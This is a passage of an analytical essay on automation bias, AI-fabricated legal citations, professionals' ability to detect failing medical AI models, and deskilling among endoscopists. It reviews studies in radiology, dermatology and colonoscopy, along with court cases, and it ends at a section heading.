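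Changing a judgment in response to AI isn't always a sign of bias. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiology residents gave for revising their readings after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, they were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. The software is meant to make readers look again at spots they overlooked, but becoming more certain without looking again is closer to automation bias.

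### When the software stays silent

The most worrying error in screening is a cancer that the software doesn't mark, because nothing prompts the radiologist to look again. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a commercial product and 10 readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, the same cases with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the software had got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 false alarms.

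The median reader found 71% of the cancers that the software had missed when reading alone, but only 39% when using the software. Most of the readers were experienced, so experience did not fully protect them from this effect, although the abstract does not break the results down by experience.

False alarms had the opposite effect. The median reader correctly cleared 21% of these healthy women when reading alone and 39% with the software, even though it had marked something suspicious in each. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the 10 readers marked a false finding without AI, but only two did so with it. The software had given the areas it marked on that mammogram low suspicion scores of 35% and 10%, which may have reassured readers. This study therefore found a large omission effect and no sign of commission,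 whereas readers in the brain scan study followed false marks.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane uses the eye-tracking data to argue that readers missed more cancers because their visual search had contracted. But the contraction was small. Readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with the software and 0.47 without it, a drop of about 6%, while the share of cancers they found fell by almost half. They may have looked at many of the cancers they missed and dismissed them because the software hadn't marked them. If so, a clinic could not rule out automation bias by checking that its radiologists looked at the whole image.

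*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports as limitations that the study used a single vendor's software and that the readers had little experience of working with AI. With more experience, readers might learn to give less weight to the absence of an AI flag, or they might come to rely on it more.

Radiologists do better with AI in tests that don't concentrate on the software's errors. In another eye-tracking study, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms. With AI, their overall ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue improved by about 4%, and they spent more time looking at the suspicious areas (Hall, 2025). The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8%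 for ordinary reading. Slightly fewer women in the AI group developed cancers between screenings, though the difference could be due to chance.

These results are compatible with serious automation bias. Suppose 1,000 screened women have cancer and the software misses 150 of them. If readers find 39% of those 150 cancers instead of 71%, they miss 48 more than they would have without the software. But they make up for this if the software helps them find an extra 6% of the other 850, which is 51 cancers. Screening can therefore find more cancers overall while leaving the women whose cancers the software misses worse off.

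The women harmed may have something in common. If a model tends to miss architectural distortion, for example, the harm would fall mainly on women whose cancers appear that way. An average across all women would hide this, and a woman could not detect it from her own clear result.

### Lawyers who file invented cases

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, complete with names, dates and quotations. Any lawyer can catch this kind of error by looking up the decision, whereas in medicine it is often hard to say whether a doctor who missed an AI's error could have caught it.

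Yet lawyers keep filing citations invented by AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, a New York judge in 2023 fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since kept a database of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases worldwide, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company. Of the 1,492 American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by late October.

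The numbers don't measure how common the problem is. Charlotin stresses that the database covers only decisions in which a court dealt with fake citations. Nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and checked its output properly. Most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI tools at work, according to a survey cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), so the 587 cases may be a small share of a very large number of filings. The increase could also reflect growing use of AI and more suspicious judges.

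Still, every one of these lawyers had the skill to do the check in minutes but failed to do it.

Whether this is automation bias depends on what the lawyer was thinking. If he asked a chatbot for precedents, believed the answer and filed it, he made an error of commission. But in *Mata*, the judge found bad faith, based partly on "conscious avoidance". Someone who suspects that a case is fake and decides not to check is not suffering from a bias. A lawyer may also sign a brief without knowing that AI was used. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware lawyer who received a brief from other lawyers at the last minute. He took responsibility for its false citations, but his mistake was to rely on his colleagues.

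Senior lawyers have long signed briefs that juniors drafted, probably without looking up every case. That was reasonable, because a junior might misread a decision but was very unlikely to invent one. Some lawyers may simply have carried the habit over to AI tools, which sometimes do invent cases.

This excuse has weakened since 2023. Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, says the problem persists despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that had rules on using AI and had trained more than 200 staff. Like the physicians in Pakistan, he had been taught about the risk but still made the error, and his filing included quotations that didn't exist. When he learned this, he deleted the quotation marks but did not correct what the filing claimed about the cases.

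Lawyers may also check AI output less carefully once they switch to software designed for their profession. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Other lawyers may not realise that they are relying on AI. A blog post, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), quotes a *Guardian* report about a senior British prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case, apparently taken from an AI answer shown during an internet search.

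### Who catches the invented cases

Charlotin's database has no column for who noticed the error, but published cases suggest that the other side or the court usually does. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the plaintiff's lawyer discovered that six cases cited by the defendant's side didn't exist. The defendant's side blamed formatting errors and cited more fake cases, for a total of 23. A federal judge in New York ordered another lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

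Opposing lawyers don't always notice invented citations. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which the judges found at least three apparently fictitious cases while preparing for the hearing. One judge asked the opposing lawyer why he hadn't raised the matter. In a Mississippi case, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides filed invented citations that their local lawyers had signed off on. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court* recounts that the judge discovered the problem herself and removed every lawyer from the case.

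When a lawyer cites an invented case, the opposing lawyer reads the same document and gains by exposing the mistake, and a judge reads it after that. This gives the client a protection that patients lack. No opponent routinely reviews a mammogram that a radiologist has read as clear in the hope of proving the radiologist wrong. Lawyers and expert witnesses may do so in a malpractice suit, but only after the cancer has been found.

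But this protection covers only some of a lawyer's errors. Hicks notes that AI can also make arguments that subtly hurt the client. An opposing lawyer will point out a fake case, but has no reason to mention that the AI missed the client's best argument. If the client's own lawyer misses it too, the client may lose without learning why.

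## Whether professionals can recognise a failing model

A doctor may catch a wrong diagnosis without noticing that the software is getting worse. Experiments on automation bias mostly test whether professionals catch individual errors, by planting wrong answers and counting how many professionals accept them. The argument for delegated trust also depends on professionals noticing when a system gets worse, because it assumes that competence in a field extends to judging the AI systems people use there.

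Two papers published within a month of each other in summer 2026 seem to conflict on whether professionals can recognise a failing model. In one, physicians resisted bad AI advice that misled laypeople. In the other, physicians failed to learn that an AI system was wrong, even though they saw the outcome of every case.

### Wrong diagnoses with fluent explanations

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested nearly 800 laypeople and physicians with AI systems that diagnose skin conditions from photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

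In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training decided whether photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. After a short tutorial, each person judged 12 photographs both with and without the AI's diagnosis. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two, close to its usual accuracy. Some participants saw only the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation.

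The written explanations came from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images. A different model made the diagnoses. The researchers gave GPT-4V each diagnosis and asked for brief reasons based on the image, so it generated explanations supporting wrong diagnoses as readily as right ones.

| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (percentage points) | Change when the AI was wrong (percentage points) |
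|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. They still raised accuracy by 7.7 points overall, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the effects in the table stayed the same but the model was right less than about 61% of the time, people who read the written explanations would do worse than without AI. They would probably not notice that the model had got worse, since they tended to follow these explanations even when dermatologists had rated them as poor.

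The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They looked at photographs of 34 possible skin conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma, and typed in up to three diagnoses for each. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. With its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, compared with 11.5% without it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever kind of explanation they saw.

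In an interview for Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while laypeople use the explanation to form their opinion. This is plausible, since a doctor who knows what the rash of Lyme disease looks like can compare the explanation with that knowledge.

The physicians' accuracy also held up because it was low to begin with. On their own, they were right about only one photograph in nine. If they did about as well on the photographs that the AI got wrong, bad advice could lower their accuracy by no more than 11 or 12 percentage points. The laypeople started at about 70%, so their accuracy could drop much more. A physician who could not identify a rash and copied the AI's wrong diagnosis would not lower the average, because he would have been wrong anyway.

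The same figures suggest that the physicians caught few errors. If their accuracy on those photographs stayed at about 11.5%, they gave the right diagnosis for only about one in nine of the AI's mistakes. The AI didn't make their diagnoses worse, but a patient who relies on a doctor to correct the AI needs the doctor to reach the right diagnosis when the AI is wrong.

A comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task, is better evidence that expertise helps. Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. After statistical adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. However, this measure can confuse deference with ignorance. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 78% chance of missing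 both cases that the AI got wrong, and would then be counted as deferential.

Other experiments found that expertise gave less protection. Xu and colleagues contrast their result with *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), in which wrong advice about chest X-rays also misled physicians. The physicians in Pakistan, who had taken an AI course, also did worse with wrong advice. Physicians seem harder to mislead than laypeople about skin conditions, but the evidence doesn't show that they reliably spot an AI's mistakes.

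### When the AI answers first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's diagnosis. Some gave their own diagnosis first. Others saw the AI's diagnosis immediately, answered, and then reconsidered with the AI's output hidden.

Among physicians who read written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. According to Columbia DBMI, the researchers had not expected to see the effect so clearly in experienced clinicians, but the evidence for it is weak. After adjusting for other differences between participants, the gap was about 12 points and could easily have been due to chance. The experiment divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, leaving only about 19 in each.

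The order also made no clear difference to the final accuracy of physicians or laypeople. Many participants in the German eye clinic study wanted the doctor to form an opinion before looking at the AI's diagnosis. These results give that preference some support, since a doctor who has already committed to an answer has a reason to defend it. They don't show that patients would get more correct diagnoses.

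### Sixty patients with meaningless labels

Vinas, Blanco and Matute came closer to testing whether physicians can recognise a failing model in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026). They recruited physicians through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and asked each to decide whether to give an experimental drug to 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome. An AI system had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians saw one patient at a time, and after each decision they immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

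A patient's label had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 different physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective). Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug as the correct rating.

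| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct answer for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the "highly sensitive" label and thought it worked better for them. In the second, they also failed to notice that the drug did nothing. An earlier study by the same team had found the same pattern among anonymous internet users. The physicians in the first experiment averaged 13 years of professional experience, but this did not seem to help them.

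In the first experiment, the physicians made the labels look right by giving the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" group would recover, compared with 48% of the other group. A physician who noticed only each group's recovery rate would conclude that the AI had sorted the patients well. To discover the error, she would have to compare the treated patients in the two groups.

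This could also happen in a real hospital. If doctors watch patients more closely when the software flags them as high-risk, they will find more problems in those patients, and the software will look more accurate than it is.

Sixty patients is also a small sample. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With numbers that small, observed recovery rates will often differ by 14 percentage points through luck alone, and occasionally by twice that, even when the true rates are identical. A physician who began by believing the labels and weighed the evidence sensibly might still believe them a little at the end. The average gap of 18.5 points between the two ratings shows that physicians relied on the labels, but it doesn't show that every one of them was unreasonable to do so.

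The physicians' mistake is harder to excuse in the second experiment. A typical physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and the two groups recovered at the same rate, which is enough evidence to doubt that the drug was very effective. The ratings for the "highly sensitive" group were close to 70 in both experiments, which is also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Physicians may have remembered how often treated patients recovered without considering how often untreated patients did.

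### Objections to the experiment

The participants said they were doctors, but nobody checked their credentials. Vinas and colleagues used Prolific's filter for profession and asked two more questions, which excluded no one. If some participants were lying, the sample was more like the internet users in the earlier study, and the similar results would be less surprising. It seems unlikely that enough of them lied to explain effects this large, but a replication in a hospital would settle the question.

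A more serious objection is that real doctors never work with so little information. They know something about the disease, can read the patient's history, and would ask how an AI system arrived at its labels. The researchers deliberately removed all of this so that only the labels and outcomes could influence the decisions. They also did not say whether anyone had validated the system. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to it may have been sensible under those conditions, since most doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to.

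That defence explains the treatment decisions better than the ratings. A doctor may reasonably follow a protocol while privately doubting it, but these physicians also reported that the drug worked better for one group. The physicians in the first experiment afterwards rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, so most of them had not grown very suspicious.

The experiment also can't show how much of the effect is specific to AI, because no group received labels from a human specialist or a printed guideline. It didn't compare physicians with and without research training either. Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians with strong training in clinical research might do better. This would be worth testing because hospitals could put such physicians in charge of vetting software.

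### Why the two results differ

In the skin experiment, physicians could use their medical knowledge. When the AI called a rash Lyme disease, they could check the diagnosis by looking at the rash. In the experiment with the invented disease, their medical knowledge didn't help, and the only way to discover the error was to track outcomes across many patients. Under those conditions, the physicians behaved much like everyone else.

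This fits the view that expertise protects people only where it applies, and it means the two papers conflict less than they first seem to. Xu and colleagues tested checks of individual cases, and their physicians never had to decide whether the model was reliable or getting worse. The physicians in the other study had nothing to examine in the individual case and could find the fault only by comparing groups. Vetting a model mostly requires the ability to make such comparisons, because no single mammogram can show that the software has started to miss more cancers.

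In some ways the invented disease made vetting easier than it is in practice. Physicians learned the outcome within seconds, every patient had a clear result, and the AI was equally useless throughout. In a clinic, results may arrive months later, and the model may have worked well for years before it began to fail. On the other hand, with a real disease, a doctor might find a label suspicious for medical reasons, for instance if the software kept rating frail patients low-risk. That would help with faults that look wrong in a single patient, but not with those that show up only as a change in a rate.

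### How many cancers it takes to notice

The arithmetic of screening shows how hard it is to notice such a change from experience. Suppose mammography software used to find 90% of cancers and now finds 80%. A clinic wants to run a test that has only a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of noticing the drop if it is real. With *p*₀ for the old sensitivity and *p*₁ for the new one, the number of cancers it needs is approximately

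n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

For 90% and 80%, this gives 86 cancers. If 6 in every 1,000 screened women have cancer, the clinic has to screen about 14,000 women to see that many.

Of those 86 cancers, the software would have missed about 9 before the drop and would miss about 17 after it. The only evidence that the model is failing is therefore about eight extra missed cancers among 14,000 women. A radiologist working at the average pace in the German PRAIM study would take about three years to read that many examinations, and would notice one extra miss every four or five months if she heard about all of them. The 12 PRAIM sites together screened that many women in less than three weeks.

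The calculation also assumes that the clinic knows the old figure was exactly 90%. If it has to estimate that figure from its own earlier cases, it needs about 200 cancers from before the drop and another 200 from after. If the software has become worse only for women with one kind of breast tissue, who account for a tenth of all cancers, the clinic has to screen ten times as many women to find enough cancers in that group.

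A severe failure is much easier to notice. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, a radiologist would usually need to see only about ten cancers to detect the change, which would take about four months at the pace of the PRAIM study. Individual professionals can therefore provide some protection against a disastrous model, but very little against one that has become moderately worse.

### Missed cancers surface late

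These figures assume that every cancer is known, including those the software missed, but at first the clinic knows only about the ones somebody found. In the Swedish MASAI trial, according to Sánchez, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 per 1,000 were found between screenings. About one in five of the known cancers was therefore found only after the woman had received a clear result.

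Those late cancers would be the clearest sign of a failing model. The German programme invites women every two years, so a clinic may have to wait that long for a full count of the cancers it missed. By the time the clinic had good figures for one version of the software, an update could well have replaced that version.

Automation bias inflates the early figures. In the British eye-tracking study, the median reader who used the software found only 39% of the cancers that it missed. Suppose a clinic's readers find the same share and also recall every woman whose cancer the software marks. Before the drop, out of 100 cancers, the software finds 90 and the readers find about 4 of the other 10. The clinic knows of 94 cancers, so the software seems to have found 96% of them. After the drop, the software finds 80 and the readers find about 8 of the other 20. The clinic then knows of 88 cancers,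 and the software seems to have found 91% of them.

A fall of ten percentage points now looks like a fall of five, and the clinic needs about twice as many known cancers to detect it. As the radiologists rely more on the software, they find fewer of its misses, so it appears to perform better.

### Whether explanations help

If outcomes arrive too late to show that a model is failing, professionals might still recognise the failure by looking at what it bases its predictions on. Ribeiro and colleagues' text classifier is an encouraging example, because a list of the words behind one prediction was enough to reveal that it was flawed. Many developers hope that explanations of medical AI will help doctors recognise failing models in the same way.

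There is little evidence on whether professionals can recognise a failing model. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a systematic review of 37 studies that applied explainable AI to images of skin cancer. Only three measured how the explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

The results of such tests are mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians diagnosed images alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, then with its explanations too. Adding the explanations made them more confident but not more accurate. However, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 participants were more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone. The gain was unrelated to the dermatologists' level of experience.

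The AI in the 2023 study looked for specific signs of melanoma and diagnosed it if it found at least two. Its explanation listed those signs and outlined where it had detected them. A dermatologist who can see that one of the signs isn't there has a good reason to reject the diagnosis. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, another model made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V's explanations did not contribute to it. Refuting one of them would reveal a flaw in GPT-4V's explanation, but not how the other model had gone wrong.

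In Xu and colleagues' study, physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points when the AI gave only a diagnosis and by 17.7 when it added a written explanation, though the difference could be due to chance. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) points out that physicians who received written explanations had a better sense of when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. That could help doctors decide which cases need a second opinion.

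Unlike these experiments, a 2023 *JAMA* study by Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations would reveal a systematic fault in a model. The researchers showed 457 American hospital clinicians nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. For some patients, the clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. One version always suggested pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older.

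Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw heat maps that could have revealed the bias, because the maps highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis. These clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

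The clinicians saw too few cases to work out the pattern from the predictions alone, so the heat maps were their best chance. The clinicians may not have known how to read the maps, or may have paid more attention to the prediction. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment is a few years old, and explanations in plain language might work better than heat maps, although plain-language explanations misled the laypeople in Xu and colleagues' study the most. An explanation can probably help a professional find a fault if it shows what the model relied on and the professional has the time and knowledge to check it.

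### Who found the faults

In most of the best-known cases of failing medical software, researchers with access to records on thousands of patients discovered the fault.

Epic, a company that supplies record systems to many American hospitals, also makes a model that predicts sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when University of Michigan researchers tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays, in a study published in 2021. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. At the alert threshold used by the university's hospital, the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before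 they use it.

Doctors at the bedside must have noticed many of the false alarms. But many false alarms are normal in a system that warns of a dangerous condition, and could even seem a sign of caution. The missed patients were harder to see, because the software raised no alarm for them and the doctors diagnosed them in the usual way. Sánchez similarly notes that a clinician can recognise an obvious contradiction in one patient, but that routine use in this case did not reveal how poorly the model was performing across all patients.

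The second case shows that a model can work exactly as designed and still be badly wrong. Many American health systems used commercial software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex illnesses. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that the software underestimated the needs of Black patients. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and this prediction was used as a measure of how ill the patient was. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores.

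The researchers discovered this by obtaining the scores and medical records of nearly 50,000 patients at one hospital and comparing Black and white patients with the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker. Removing the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those the software automatically selected for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that doctors, who had some say in who joined the programme, corrected only a small part of the bias. A doctor who saw a sick Black patient with a low score might have overruled the software for that patient, but she would also have needed to know the scores and illnesses of many white patients to discover the pattern.

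In a third case, expert knowledge seems to have been more useful. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) describes reports that IBM's Watson system for cancer care had recommended unsafe or incorrect treatments. Internal assessments had identified the problem before journalists made it public, though IBM disputed parts of the reporting. An oncologist can recognise an unsafe treatment in a single patient, so finding this kind of fault doesn't require thousands of records. But the doctors and patients who used the system could act on the internal assessments only if somebody told them about the findings.

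Tzortzatou Nanopoulou suggests that a lack of "AI literacy" contributed to all three failures, and presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Better training might have led hospitals to ask for local results before they switched on the sepsis model. It would have helped an individual doctor using the cost-based software less, because even a doctor who understood algorithmic bias would have had no access to the data that revealed it.

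In a more recent example, the Google mammography system recommended recalling far too many women in London. The research team noticed the problem because it was tracking recall rates, which are available as soon as the software has read the images. But recall rates don't show which women turn out to have cancer, so they could not have revealed whether the system was missing more cancers than before.

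## Loss of skill among professionals who use AI

A doctor who is good at catching an AI system's mistakes when it is introduced could be worse at it ten years later. The argument for delegated trust depends on this not happening. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Some endoscopists use AI on some days but not others, so researchers can measure how well they still perform without it.

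### What counts as losing a skill

Deskilling means losing an ability through reliance on AI, while never-skilling means failing to acquire it because AI did the work during training. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the terms together. *AI In Dental Education* adds that a never-skilled graduate is someone whose school let her advance without learning to reason on her own, though she may still be good at using AI. A deskilled doctor might recover the ability with practice, but a never-skilled one would have to learn it from the beginning.

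A doctor who has used AI can also do worse without it because she tries less hard. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants AI help with 12 fraction problems and then took it away. Those participants then solved fewer problems and skipped more than people who had never had help. Few people forget how to do fractions while doing 12 problems, so much of the drop was probably a loss of persistence.

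Or the endoscopist may have shifted her attention to something more useful. If software reliably spots small growths, she could spend less time scanning for them and more time flattening folds that hide part of the bowel. Her patients might then be better off whenever she has the software, even though she would do worse without it.

In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) proposes two measurements that help separate these cases. "Tool-removal cost" is the difference between someone's performance with the tool and without it, measured at about the same time. The "epistemic transfer effect" is how much earlier AI use changes later unaided performance on new problems, compared with spending that time another way. Someone who multiplies faster with a calculator has a tool-removal cost, but may be as good at mental arithmetic as ever. To show deskilling, researchers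 have to compare people who used the AI with similar people who didn't.

### The Polish study

An adenoma is a growth in the bowel lining that can turn into cancer years later. Endoscopists remove the ones they find, which prevents some cancers. Nobody knows how many adenomas a patient had, so clinics judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Among similar patients, an endoscopist with a higher rate presumably misses fewer. A Dutch study with ten years of follow-up, reported in GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate*, linked detection rates even to cancers that appeared more than four years after the examination.

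*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in November and December 2021 to mark suspected growths on the endoscopist's screen. As part of a randomised trial, the software then turned on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, while people got used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

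The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, on days when it was off. This was a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, the endoscopists missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% comes from comparing two periods, and other things changed between them. *Brainrot* (2026) says this shows that AI substantially reduced the physicians' ability, and mentions that the colonoscopies were randomised, but the randomisation only decided whether the software was on or off after it was introduced.

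### Whether the patients changed

Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Patients from the waiting lists may have been less likely to have adenomas than the centres' earlier patients.

Budzyń and colleagues point out that the second group contained more men, who have adenomas more often, so the detection rate should have risen. But the patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered it. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of all patients in the study aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. Age alone could explain the whole fall only if the share of older patients had dropped by about 29 percentage points, far more than the small change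 in median age suggests. The fall also remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. An unrecorded difference between the groups is harder to rule out, because the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera. If endoscopists hurried because the waiting list was moving faster, they would have found fewer adenomas without having lost any skill.

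The results on days with AI add to the doubt. With the software on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. If they had simply come to depend on the software, we would expect them to do at least as well with it as they had before. They may have searched so much less carefully that the software couldn't make up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

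The fall was also uneven. The centre with the highest detection rate dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%, while the one with the lowest went from 21.7% to 20.9%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could partly be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why some centres fell more than others, but it would explain the fall in the average only if the four centres' combined results were unusually good in the first three months. The five women among the endoscopists accounted for over 60% of the total fall. There is no obvious reason why AI would erode women's skills more than men's, so differences in their centres or patients may have played a part.

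*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises a different objection, that the study's other measures did not decline significantly, which it considers hard to reconcile with real skill loss. This seems too strong. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, a proportional drop similar to that in the detection rate. The drop was not statistically significant because the number varies so much from patient to patient. Advanced adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer, did hold steady at about 0.06 per examination. That is mildly reassuring, but the endoscopists found only about 90 in the whole study, so a fall of a fifth could easily have gone unnoticed.

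The study also tested only one AI system. Budzyń and colleagues reply that it performs much like its competitors, so there is no reason to think the effect is specific to that system.

### Lost skill or less effort

Even if the fall was real and the patients were comparable, three months is a very short time in which to lose a skill built up over 28 years, especially as the endoscopists went on doing colonoscopies without AI throughout. To rule out ordinary changes over time, Budzyń and colleagues say that such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to change much in a few months. If so, they were also unlikely to lose skill in that time because of AI.

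Their explanation has more to do with effort than with skill. They assume that people who get used to decision support become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues fits this, since endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the screen when they had AI. When an endoscopist working without AI misses an adenoma, it makes no difference to the patient whether the cause was lack of skill or lack of attention. The cause does matter for what happens next, because attention can come back quickly.

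In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the fall as "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn to other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the software is absent or wrong.

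The claim that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening goes too far. If endoscopists had moved their attention to something more valuable, some other result should have improved. The study found no such improvement, though it measured very few of the things that might have improved. Reallocation remains possible, but the study shows only a fall in detection.

Two other correspondents, Levartovsky and Kopylov, worry that the loss could be larger than the figures show, because the detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, a different type of precancerous growth. They also fear that endoscopists will wait for the software's markings and stop searching systematically. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the loss might be greater for serrated lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They describe their study as designed to generate hypotheses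 and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Longer studies in Japan and Norway

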